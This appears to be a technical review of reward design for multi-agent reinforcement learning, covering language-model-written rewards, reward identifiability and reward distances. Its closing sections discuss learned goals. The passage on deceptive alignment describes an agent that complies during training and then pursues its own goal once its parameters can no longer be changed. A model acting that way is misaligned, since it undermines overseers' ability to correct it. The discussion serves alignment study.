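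where $J$ now stands for the internal return and the derivatives apply at the best policy $\pi^*$ for the weights $w$. The matrix $\nabla^2_{\pi\pi}J$, called the Hessian, contains all the second derivatives of the return with respect to the policy. A policy with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which makes this formula impractical for large networks.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the Hessian by training two policies. One maximises the internal return. The other, $\pi_\varepsilon$, maximises the internal return plus a small number $\varepsilon$ times the selection measure. If the internal reward is a weighted sum of events, the gradient for weight $i$ is approximately

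$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{N_i(\pi_\varepsilon) - N_i(\pi^*)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $N_i$ is the expected discounted number of times event $i$ happens. Suppose that a football agent trained on its internal reward makes 10 passes and concedes 2 goals per match, while the second policy makes 8 passes and concedes 1.5 goals. The method then lowers the reward for passing and makes the weight on conceding more negative, which increases the conceding penalty.

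The program updates the weights, both policies, and their critics together, without waiting for the policies to finish training. It also gives the policies a bonus for randomness, which ensures that each set of weights has a single best policy, and gradually removes the bonus. Zeng and colleagues prove that the process converges to a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer help, though this need not be the best set of weights. The proven rate of convergence is also very slow, since making the bound on the squared gradient ten times smaller takes about ten billion times as many steps. If the bonus stays fixed, a thousand times as many are enough, but the result may be poor by the original measure.

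The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a policy stored as a table. It also requires the agent to have some chance of starting in each state, and it sets several conditions on how smoothly returns change. The researchers also used the method to train a small language model to write cheerful tweets, but the theorem does not cover neural networks.

The guarantee covers one agent in a world whose rules do not depend on the reward weights. In a team whose members have different learned rewards, changing one agent's weights changes its behaviour, which in effect changes the rules for its team-mates. Zeng and colleagues leave that case to future work. Treating the whole team as one agent would avoid the problem, but such an agent maximises a single return, so the theorem would not cover giving each member its own reward.

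In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) consider a leader agent and a follower agent. The leader does not know the follower's reward and cannot set it. It can only change the conditions in which the follower acts, either directly or through its own behaviour, and observe the response. To choose those conditions well, the leader has to predict how the follower would respond to others, so it estimates the follower's reward from the follower's behaviour.

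Such an estimate may differ from the true reward by a potential-based bonus, because both rewards lead to the same behaviour. The difference matters only if the environment changes. Suppose the follower values only getting through a door, but the estimate wrongly includes 3 points for choosing "forward" near it. If the leader makes the floor slippery, so that "forward" no longer moves the follower, the estimate still includes the 3 points and predicts the wrong response.

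Kusaka and colleagues propose combining observations from the different conditions that the leader creates as it learns. They prove that, if these conditions vary enough, the observations identify the follower's reward up to a constant that does not affect the leader's gradient. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, much like an internal reward built from events, and that the follower always responds optimally apart from a fixed degree of randomness. In their experiments, the leader did about as well as one that knew the true reward. The method covers only a single follower. A follower that is still learning would not satisfy the assumptions, because its behaviour would reflect its inexperience as well as its reward.

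## Rewards written and reweighted by language models

Evolution and gradient methods adjust reward weights according to their effects on training, without using information about what the events mean. A language model can propose a reward before any agent has played. The designers describe the objective in words, and the model writes reward code or a list of weights. Agents then train on this reward, and the model usually revises it after reading the training results.

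Most early work of this kind involved a single robot. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, cite Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 wrote rewards that outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. They argue that hand-crafted rewards are becoming obsolete for teams of agents too. In their view, an engineer who turns an intention into numbers loses some of its meaning. "Collaborate efficiently" implies little duplicated effort, a sensible division of work and smooth handovers, but a weighted sum of events captures only part of that. They suggest that a language model can interpret the phrase and so could write a reward that covers aspects an engineer would miss. They also claim that a model can revise the reward as the agents change, and that objectives in plain language stay closer to what people want because people can read and check them.

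This is a position paper, and its five experiments are proposals. Su and colleagues acknowledge that there are few demonstrations with several agents, that an instruction to cooperate can mean many things, and that frequent changes to the reward may destabilise learning.

In *LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the reward for robots that had to assemble into a shape. A robot received 1 if it was inside the shape, clear of its neighbours and done exploring the free space nearby, and 0 otherwise. The model also wrote a simple policy for the robots to imitate, and both stayed fixed throughout training. *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) let models revise the reward between training runs. When two robot arms failed to lift a pot by 5 centimetres, one model advised a stronger reward for lifting, and another raised the weight on height from 80 to 200, stopped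 squaring the height and cut the weight on balance from 2 to 1. If the lifting reward was the weight times the squared height in metres, it was worth 0.2 at 5 centimetres before the change and 10 afterwards. The larger weight accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the new formula for a factor of 20, so comparing only the weights would understate the change in incentive.

### Reward programs chosen by task score

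*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The team gets 20 points for each soup it delivers and nothing for the actions leading up to the delivery. An episode lasts 200 steps.

The language model received a description of the task, a list of the quantities that the game reports and a summary of earlier attempts. It wrote four reward programs in each of two generations. A program gives each cook $i$ a bonus $b_i$, and the cook trains on

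$$r_i = r^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, b_i$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed number. Automatic checks rejected programs that crashed or gave different outputs for the same input, though the model could try to repair faulty code. New agents then trained from scratch on each valid program for 21 rounds. The program whose agents scored the most task points won, and the bonuses did not count towards this score.

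Before the second generation, the model also received three measurements of teamwork: how unevenly the bonuses were split between the cooks, how closely their bonuses rose and fell together, and how strongly their actions depended on each other. If one cook collected 30 bonus points and the other 10, the first measure would be $(30 - 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5$. These measurements influenced what the model wrote next but not which program won.

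| Kitchen | Task reward only | Best of first generation | Best of second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

Relative to the starting score, the gains were largest in the two kitchens where the cooks have to pass things to each other or avoid blocking a narrow loop. Urgun and Gungor report a nearly 12-fold rise in deliveries in Coordination Ring, which matches the rise in points. But their table gives 0.15 deliveries per episode for the baseline, which would be worth only 3 points and is probably a misprint for 0.65.

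The baseline agents had no shaping, so the results show that the model's bonuses were better than none, but not whether they were better than bonuses a person would have written. The published spread in the scores is between episodes, so it doesn't measure how much the results might vary between training runs with the same program.

### New weights in the middle of training

An operator may want to change a team's priorities during training, for instance from speed to safety. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a language model turns the operator's instructions into new reward weights.

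The researchers wrote five features by hand for each task. In Simple Spread, where three agents must each cover a different landmark, the features describe how close the agents are to landmarks, how well the team covers all of them, whether agents avoid collisions, how spread out they are and how fast they move. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, reads an instruction and gives each feature a weight between 0 and 5. The weighted features form a potential,

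$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\,\phi_j(s)$$

and the agents receive a potential-based bonus on top of the task reward. The bonus was only about 5% as large as the task reward.

In the most extreme condition, the program requested new weights from the language model at the start of every episode. The weights varied because the instructions changed during training and the model's output is partly random. In Simple Spread, agents with no bonus succeeded in 74.4% of episodes, while agents with constantly changing weights succeeded in 15.2%.

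Keddouri and colleagues offer several explanations for the collapse. One is that the bonuses no longer cancel if the weights change between two steps. This cannot be the main reason, because the weights in the experiments changed only between episodes. Within an episode the bonuses still cancelled, apart from the potential of the last state.

Experience replay is more likely to cause trouble. The agents learned from a memory of the last 5,000 episodes, and each stored step kept the bonus it had earned under the weights in use at the time. If the potential next to a landmark equals the weight on closeness and is zero elsewhere, then without discounting, an agent in an episode with a weight of 5 earns 5 points for arriving and loses 5 for leaving. With a weight of 1, it earns and loses 1 point. Neither episode rewards an agent for going back and forth. But the learner's estimates blend many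 episodes. If most of the stored arrivals come from high-weight episodes and most of the departures from low-weight ones, each round trip appears to gain up to 4 points.

The researchers tested two remedies. The first divides training into phases and freezes the weights within each phase. The second uses a moving average, in which the model's latest answer counts for only a fifth:

$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.2\,w_{\text{model}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{old}}$$

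They also ran all the conditions in two other tasks. In Level-Based Foraging, agents can collect food only if enough of them lift it together. In the StarCraft task, three marines fight three enemy marines. The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over five training runs.

| Weights | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 74.4 | 0.1 | 98.8 |
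| New weights every episode | 15.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 |
| Frozen within phases | 84.1 | 94.4 | 99.8 |
| Moving average | 86.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 |

Both remedies beat the baseline in Simple Spread, and the difference between them could be due to chance. In foraging, even constantly changing weights worked, because agents without a bonus rarely discovered how to lift food together. Keddouri and colleagues suggest that unstable weights do the most harm to teams that can already learn the task fairly well on their own. They present this as a hypothesis because they had only one task for each level of difficulty. They also say fixed, hand-set weights on the same features would plausibly have solved the foraging task, but they did not test any.

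The success of the moving average suggests that stale memory may not be the whole explanation. If the model raises a weight from 1 to 5, the average reaches 4.6 within ten episodes, so the memory is almost as out of date after a change of instruction as it would be without averaging. But the average does cut random variation between answers, to about a third if the answers vary independently. Much of the harm may therefore have come from repeatedly asking the same question. Another result suggests that the harm also depends on the learning method. With a simpler method than QMIX, which just adds up the agents' value estimates, constantly changing weights lowered success only from 80.0% to 75.2%, well within the variation between runs, even though this method used the same kind of memory.

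A direct test of the memory explanation would store the five feature values with each step and recalculate the whole bonus with the current weights whenever the learner reuses the step. The study did not include this condition.

It did include an attempt to retrain a finished agent. Starting from a Simple Spread agent that succeeded 80% of the time, the researchers fixed the reward weights to suit one of three instructions and trained for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell to 0.5% or less each time, even when the instruction was to coordinate as a team. They attribute the drop to the change in reward. But the reward weights also changed abruptly between phases in the frozen condition, and those agents did well. A control that resumed training with the old reward weights would have shown whether restarting training itself caused the drop.

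Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, change reward weights more cautiously during training. At a few checkpoints, one language model diagnoses problems and another proposes new weights. The program then copies the agents several times, briefly trains some copies on the proposed weights and one on the old weights, and adopts a proposal only if its copy earns more task reward than the copy on the old weights without becoming unstable. Wu and colleagues report better results in Level-Based Foraging than with a fixed bonus. Testing proposals against the old weights protects the agents from many bad proposals but, like population-based training, favours weights that help quickly.

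### One reward program for several scenarios

These studies used each bonus on the task the model had proposed it for. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) tested whether a single reward program could work in scenarios the model had never seen. The scenarios came from Overcooked and from SMAX, a simplified version of StarCraft battles. In SMAX, the model developed its program on three battles with five to eight allied units. The test battles had ten allied units against either eleven enemy marines or ten enemies, with random unit types on both sides in the second case.

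The language model could read the game's source code, examine recorded play, write its own analysis programs and request up to two trial training runs for each candidate reward. In one Overcooked kitchen, it found that the agents never used the second pot, so it wrote a new reward. Agents trained with that reward used both pots and raised deliveries from nine to twelve per episode.

After three generations of two candidates each, a fixed rule chose the winner. For each development scenario $m$ in the set $D$, it compared the task score $J_m$ with the score $J_m^{0}$ of agents trained on the game's default reward, and averaged the results:

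$$S = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{m \in D}\frac{J_m - J_m^{0}}{\max(|J_m^{0}|,\, 1)}$$

For win rates, which are at most 1, $S$ is the average gain. Urgun then froze the program and trained new agents on it in the test scenarios, with ten runs for each. Two comparison methods had the same number of candidates and trial runs but received standard reports instead of free access. One followed Eureka's approach and refined the best reward so far.

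| Reward in SMAX | Wins against 11 marines | Wins with random teams | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game's default | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% |
| Eureka-inspired | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Standard reports | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% |

In Overcooked, the frozen program raised task scores by 58.2% and 52.5% in two new kitchens. The default reward in Overcooked also includes hand-set bonuses, such as 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, so this is a tougher comparison than the one in the March study by Urgun and Gungor. But these bonuses normally fade during training, and Urgun kept them constant to match the new reward, so agents trained on the default reward might have scored higher with the usual schedule.

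The evidence that a reward can transfer is stronger than the evidence that GARDEN is the best way to find one. Each method ran only one search, so the ten training runs measure how reliably agents learn from a given program, not whether a second search would find one as good. GARDEN's search also made 155 calls to the language model, while each of the others made 18. Urgun had also looked at one of the two test battles in pilot work.

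The default SMAX reward gives points only for damaging enemies and winning. Like Quake's default points in Capture the Flag, it has no penalties, so part of the improvement over 51.0% could have come from adding considerations the default leaves out.

### From a sentence to a score

These results support a narrower claim than the one Su and colleagues make. In both the March study and GARDEN, a language model translated the objective into a reward program, but people had already translated it into a selection measure by deciding that a soup is worth 20 points and a victory 1. The studies show that a model can write effective rewards for an objective that already exists as a number, which is useful, but they do not establish whether words can convey the parts of the objective that the number omits.

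The selection rule does not check for such omissions. In Cramped Room, the second-generation program raised the score from 180 to 188, but average invalid deliveries also rose, from 0.25 to 0.75 per episode. A designer who disliked mistakes might have preferred the earlier program. Invalid deliveries fell in the other three kitchens, but the selection rule did not take them into account there either.

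In SMAX, a win with one survivor counts as much as a win with ten. Suppose the designers ask for agents that win while losing as few units as possible, and the model writes two programs. Agents trained on the first program win 90% of battles and average two survivors per win, while agents trained on the second program win 88% and average eight. The second program fits the request much better, but GARDEN's rule would choose the first. Because the rule averages across scenarios, it could also choose a program that makes the agents worse in one of them.

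The July study had no such selection step, since the model's weights went straight into training. But it measured success in Simple Spread by whether the agents covered every landmark, regardless of the instruction. An agent told to avoid collisions could therefore collide often and still count as successful.

A model can also judge behaviour directly against an objective stated in words. In CRAFT, a model that interprets images looks at snapshots and movement records and decides whether the robots have completed a subtask. This removes the need for a hand-written score at that stage, but the model's judgement then becomes the selection measure, so behaviour that only looks right to the model will pass. People can check the judgement against a height and an angle when the task is lifting a pot, but they have no such check for "collaborate efficiently", the kind of objective for which words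 are supposed to have the greatest advantage.

The evidence for the strong form of the claim about adaptation is weaker. Revising the reward between training runs worked in the March study and in GARDEN, and Wu and colleagues had some success with changes made during training after they had passed a trial. Applying every new answer from the language model immediately was disastrous in Simple Spread, as the caveat in *The End of Reward Engineering* would suggest. GARDEN gives the best support for the idea that one specification can serve many situations, though the specification it reused was a program rather than a sentence, and it carried over only within the same game.

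It is still an open question whether people understand objectives better in words than in code. Su and colleagues propose testing this by asking 60 participants to predict and correct agents' behaviour using objectives written in one form or the other.

### Opponents and the conceding penalty

Overcooked, Simple Spread, Level-Based Foraging, and the robot tasks in LAMARL and CRAFT have no opponents. The enemies in the StarCraft task and SMAX follow built-in rules and never learn to exploit a weak defence.

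No published study seems to have used a language model to set the penalty for conceding a goal for a team that faces learning opponents. *LLCoach* (2024) comes close in football, but its models turn match videos into plans for robot players and do not write rewards. Ma and colleagues had a language model write rewards for competitive racing in Gran Turismo, but racing does not involve conceding goals.

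The nearest thing to evidence is a pair of reward drafts from GARDEN's development. In a battle of five marines against six, agents trained on the first draft won 22 of 256 battles. The language model examined the recorded fights, including chances to fire that the agents had missed. It then removed the penalties tied to each unit's own survival, kept a shared term for preserving the team, and revised the terms for attack, evasion and the battle's outcome. Agents trained on the new draft won 238 battles. Perhaps the individual penalties had made the units too cautious. But the model changed several terms at once, and each draft had only one training run.

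DeepMind's simulated football would suit a proper test, because a language model could work out from the rules that the penalty for conceding should equal the reward for scoring. Researchers could then compare agents trained with fixed equal weights against agents whose penalty the model can revise between stages of training. If the model lowered the penalty for beginners and raised it later, and its agents learned faster, that would support the idea that the fall and rise in the evolved penalty helped the players learn.

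## What the weights reveal about the objective and the agent's goal

When selection doubles the penalty for conceding, the new weight alone is weak evidence that conceding hurts a team's chances more than its designers had assumed, or that the finished agents try harder to avoid it. These two claims need different tests, because the first concerns the designers' objective and the second concerns the goal the agent pursues.

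The designers already know that a football team should win, so at most the evolved weights might reveal how much each event contributes to winning. They show this imprecisely, because a weight can also spread by chance or because it was copied along with a good network. Even a search without these faults would leave the weights largely undetermined, because many different rewards lead to the same best play.

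### Different rewards with the same best policy

Suppose a flag game has two states. An agent without the flag can pick it up or wait, and an agent with the flag can capture it or wait. Each action takes one step, a capture puts the flag back, and play goes on forever with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. Here are three possible rewards.

| Reward | Pick-up | Capture | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captures only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
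| Equal points | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Capture penalty | 5.5 | −4 | 0 |

All three rewards have the same best policy: pick up the flag at once and capture it at once. The last reward takes away 4 points for a capture, but the agent still captures because it can't earn another 5.5 points until it has got rid of the flag, and capturing is the only way to do that. Under the best policy, the agent's future is worth 10 points when it has no flag and 5 when it has one. Capturing is therefore worth $-4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 5$, while waiting a step first is worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$.

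Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how far optimal behaviour narrows down the reward. In a given environment, a reward $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as $R_1$ if and only if one can assign each state a number $\Psi(s)$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s, a, S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

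for every action $a$, with equality exactly when $a$ is a best action under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the state that follows. The formula doubles as a recipe. Choose any $\Psi$, give each best action the reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action less than that. The capture penalty comes from choosing 10 for the state without the flag and 5 for the state with it.

Potential-based shaping is safe in every environment, but the rewards in this wider family are safe only in the one they were built for. Suppose the game adds an action for dropping the flag, worth 0 points. Agents trained on either of the first two rewards still capture the flag. An agent trained on the capture penalty drops it instead, because dropping the flag avoids the 4-point penalty and still lets the agent make another pick-up. Like the negative weight on kills in Dota 2, the −4 makes sense only alongside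 the other weights and the rules of the game.

Once the agents have learned to play well, all three rewards lead to similar numbers of captures, so a search that selects by captures can't distinguish between them. Which one the search selects depends on the starting weights, on luck and on how quickly agents learn from each reward.

An agent's mistakes can reveal more about its reward than perfect play. Suppose the probability that an agent chooses an action falls exponentially with how much worse that action is than the best one. At a typical setting, an agent that holds the flag would wait 27% of the time under equal points and 38% under the capture penalty. Skalse and colleagues proved that a policy of this kind determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that leave the average reward for each action the same. But the proof requires the agent's errors to follow the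 assumed pattern, and there is little reason to expect that a half-trained football agent's errors would.

### A new opponent changes the rules

These theorems are about one agent in an environment with fixed rules. In a team game, the other players' policies act as part of the rules while they stay fixed, so rewards that looked equivalent in training can turn out to differ when the opponent changes.

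Suppose a striker can shoot or pass, and a pass is worth 0.4 points. A sensible reward gives 1 point for a goal and 0 for a save, and an absurd one does the reverse. The goalkeeper in training saves half of all shots, so a shot is worth 0.5 on average under either reward, and the striker learns to shoot. Against a goalkeeper that saves 80% of shots, a shot is worth 0.2 under the sensible reward, and the striker should pass. Under the absurd one it is worth 0.8, and the striker should keep shooting.

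Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action has different consequences in the new environment, then for any reward that fits the training behaviour, another reward fits it equally well and gives that action whatever average value we choose.

In Capture the Flag, the designers ruled out absurd rewards by fixing the signs of the weights, but the sizes could still depend on the opponents. The proof also suggests a remedy. Behaviour in several environments narrows down the reward more than behaviour in one, so weights from separate populations would reveal more about the game if the populations had different styles of play. In simulated football, the argument for weighting scoring and conceding equally came from the rules of the game, so it didn't depend on what any population evolved.

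### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one list of weights from another is a poor way to compare rewards, because different weights can rank policies in the same order. Multiplying every weight by 100 changes the list a lot but leaves every policy's rank unchanged. If the weights are all tiny, negating them barely changes the list but reverses the ranking.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, short for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison", that avoids both problems. It takes a sample of state changes, removes the effect of potential-based shaping from both rewards, and then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the corrected rewards over the sample:

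$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites. The correction replaces each reward by

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - \gamma R(S, A, S')\big]$$

where the program draws $S$, $A$ and $S'$ at random and independently of each other. If a designer raises the potential of the state $s'$ that the agent enters, the reward for entering it goes up, but the expected reward for leaving it goes down by the same discounted amount, and the two cancel.

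When a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the correction subtracts a constant. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the distance can then be computed directly from the correlation between the uncorrected rewards. This makes it easy to compare a penalty for conceding with the match result in simulated football, where the first goal ends the match. Suppose a goal is worth 1 point, both teams win equally often, and the sample contains only the final states of matches. The distances from a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss are as follows.

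| Share of draws | No conceding penalty | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0 |

The share of draws depends on how the teams play, so the same weights can be close to the designers' objective in one population and far from it in another.

A small distance limits the harm from training on the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for reward $B$, Gleave and colleagues showed that its loss as measured by reward $A$ is at most

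$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D(R_A, R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is a typical size of reward $A$. The number $K$ depends on how well the sample covers the situations that the two best policies lead to, and it equals 1 only when the match is perfect. Suppose $K = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and every step brings either 1 or −1. Two policies can then differ by up to 200 points. A distance of 0.01 guarantees a loss of no more than 16 points, but a distance of 0.125 guarantees nothing. With a realistic $K$, the distance would have to be much smaller to be of any use.

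*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances with stronger guarantees. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. This matters for agents that stop learning before they reach the best policy. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, whereas two rewards can be far apart by EPIC and still lead to little loss. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a similar STARC distance.

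The order of these estimates is easier to trust than their sizes. In a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, the researchers compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance between the reward and its exact opposite was 1.71, and the other estimates fell between 0.90 and 1.71 in the expected order.

To compare an evolved reward with winning, researchers would need a description of the game's state that includes the score and the clock, since the value of a capture depends on both. They would also need to use the same discount factor for both rewards. This is awkward for football agents, which have a separate discount factor for each event, so their internal reward is not a single reward function in the sense these theorems require. Researchers would also have to specify the opponents, because STARC distances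 depend on the rules of the environment. Skalse and colleagues leave games with several learning agents to future work.

Liu and colleagues claimed that their football agents' rewards moved closer to the team's objective over time. Researchers could check this by calculating the distance between the two at several points in training, against the same opponents. But a large distance would not show that the evolved reward was bad, because the best reward for a learner with limited foresight may be very different from a reward for winning.

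### A reward that people can read and a goal that they cannot

So far this report has tried to explain the internal reward. A trained network's goal is a separate matter, and it can't be listed in a table the way weights can.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied terms for distinguishing the objective from the agent's goal. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A learning algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches for good network parameters. The network it finds may sometimes be an optimiser too, comparing plans by its own standard. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its standard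 the mesa-objective, from a Greek word they translate as "below".

| Level in Capture the Flag | What it searches for | Its standard | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Reward weights and other settings | Estimated chance of winning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Network parameters | Internal reward | Yes |
| The trained network, if it searches at all | Moves or plans | Unknown | No |

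Population-based training operates above the learning algorithm, so it is a meta-optimiser in the paper's terms. Evolving the reward therefore changes the standard in the second row. Nobody writes down the standard in the third row, and it might not exist, since a network can play well through learned habits without comparing plans. Watching matches can't show whether it exists, because that depends on how the network works inside.

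A network trained on a reward might not adopt that reward as its standard, and Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why. Suppose every door in a set of training mazes is red, and an agent gets 1 point for reaching a door. A network that heads for doors and a network that heads for red things score the same. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, only the first network would still head for the doors.

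More training data of the same kind would not necessarily help. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and only the light earns a reward. The delay provides enough information to work out that the reward comes from the light rather than the button press. But a network whose goal is to press the button behaves exactly like one whose goal is to turn on the light, so nothing in training favors one over the other.

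A substitute goal can be an advantage. A network with a goal based on flags can skip most of the calculation it would need if its only goal were winning, when it would have to work out repeatedly how each move affects the result. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with a child who avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts, without reasoning that an injury might slightly lower the chance of having children twenty years later. A substitute goal would have spared agents as short-sighted as those in Capture the Flag considerable computation.

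The paper also describes a more worrying possibility, called deceptive alignment. Suppose an agent will play five rounds, and the learning algorithm can change it only after the first two. The algorithm rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's own standard favours corner B. If the agent goes to B in the first round, the algorithm will change it and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent would behave this way only if it cared about what happens after its parameters change, understood that training selects it for something, and expected that selection to end. Nothing in the published work on game agents suggests that they met these conditions, and their rewards gave them no reason to plan beyond the end of a match.

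### What a reward leaves behind

In the 2022 post *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner questioned the assumption that a trained agent seeks reward. He argued that reward is better understood as something that shapes the agent. Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever processes in its network led to that action, and these processes concern rubbish and bins. The robot might later learn that pressing a button produces the reward. But it will press the button only if something in its network already favours doing so, and training has strengthened a tendency to tidy up.

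In the simplified policy update for LIIR, the return multiplies the direction that makes a recorded action more likely. The update changes the network's parameters but doesn't store the reward in them. Two reward tables that agree on everything that happened in training therefore produce the same network, given the same random numbers. If one table gives 1,000 points for an event that never occurred, the agent trained on it doesn't value that event any more than the other agent does.

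The argument allows for agents that do seek reward. An agent could learn to predict its reward and use the prediction to choose plans, and its goal would then be much closer to the reward itself. *Reward Function Design* describes this in systems where a learned value function evaluates plans before the agent carries them out. The agent follows the value function even when it conflicts with the reward, which the essay compares to people avoiding an addictive drug they know they would enjoy. Further training pulls the value function closer to the reward, and the essay warns that an agent can end up fitting the reward so well that it exploits errors in it.

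Turner's argument and this one make similar predictions for situations that the agent has met many times. After 450,000 matches of Capture the Flag, ordinary play should reflect the reward weights fairly closely, whatever goes on inside the network. The difficulty is with unfamiliar situations, where the reward has not yet corrected the agent's behavior.

### Experiments with a correct reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents that competently pursued the wrong goal even though their reward was correct. They used simple video games with randomly generated levels. In one of these, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past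 it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Their other experiments produced different substitutes for the intended goal:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
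- An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and it sometimes got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

The keys example is the most instructive for event-based rewards. The agent got no reward for keys, so someone reading its reward table would not have guessed that it would collect useless ones. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for captures could come to value picking up flags. A trained agent may therefore seek an event even if the designers, or evolution, set the reward for it to zero.

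The CoinRun agents also had a critic, which estimated future reward during training. It gave the highest value to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made this wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. Value estimates can be wrong about what the policy will do as well as about what earns reward, which is another reason not to treat the estimates in DeepMind's football videos as the players' goals.

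To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues asked whether an agent's path looked more like an attempt to reach some square or like the output of an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid, the probability that a path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the wrong square and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and they note that it doesn't naturally fit systems of several agents.

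*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added the requirement that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that it could do so after a little further training. Otherwise its failure may just reflect a lack of skill. The paper's definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal, so an agent can meet it without being a mesa-optimiser.

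In one experiment, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it. Shields gave no points but protected it from monsters. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included quiet periods, did not have this problem. A football team that has only ever met dangerous attackers might likewise keep guarding its goal against opponents that never attack, regardless of the penalty for conceding.

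Language models can make the same kind of mistake when they learn from examples instead of a reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems that each contained two unknown letters. In the examples, the model asked for their values and then gave the answer. When a problem had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

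Researchers later looked for remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with another method did learn to go for the coin. The agent kept learning in the test levels without any reward information.

### Following the wrong partner

In the experiment by Shah and colleagues that comes closest to a team game, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It gained points for visiting the right next sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

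The agent received its own recent rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. The Capture the Flag agents also received their previous reward as an input. This experiment shows that receiving reward as an input doesn't by itself make an agent choose its actions based on that reward.

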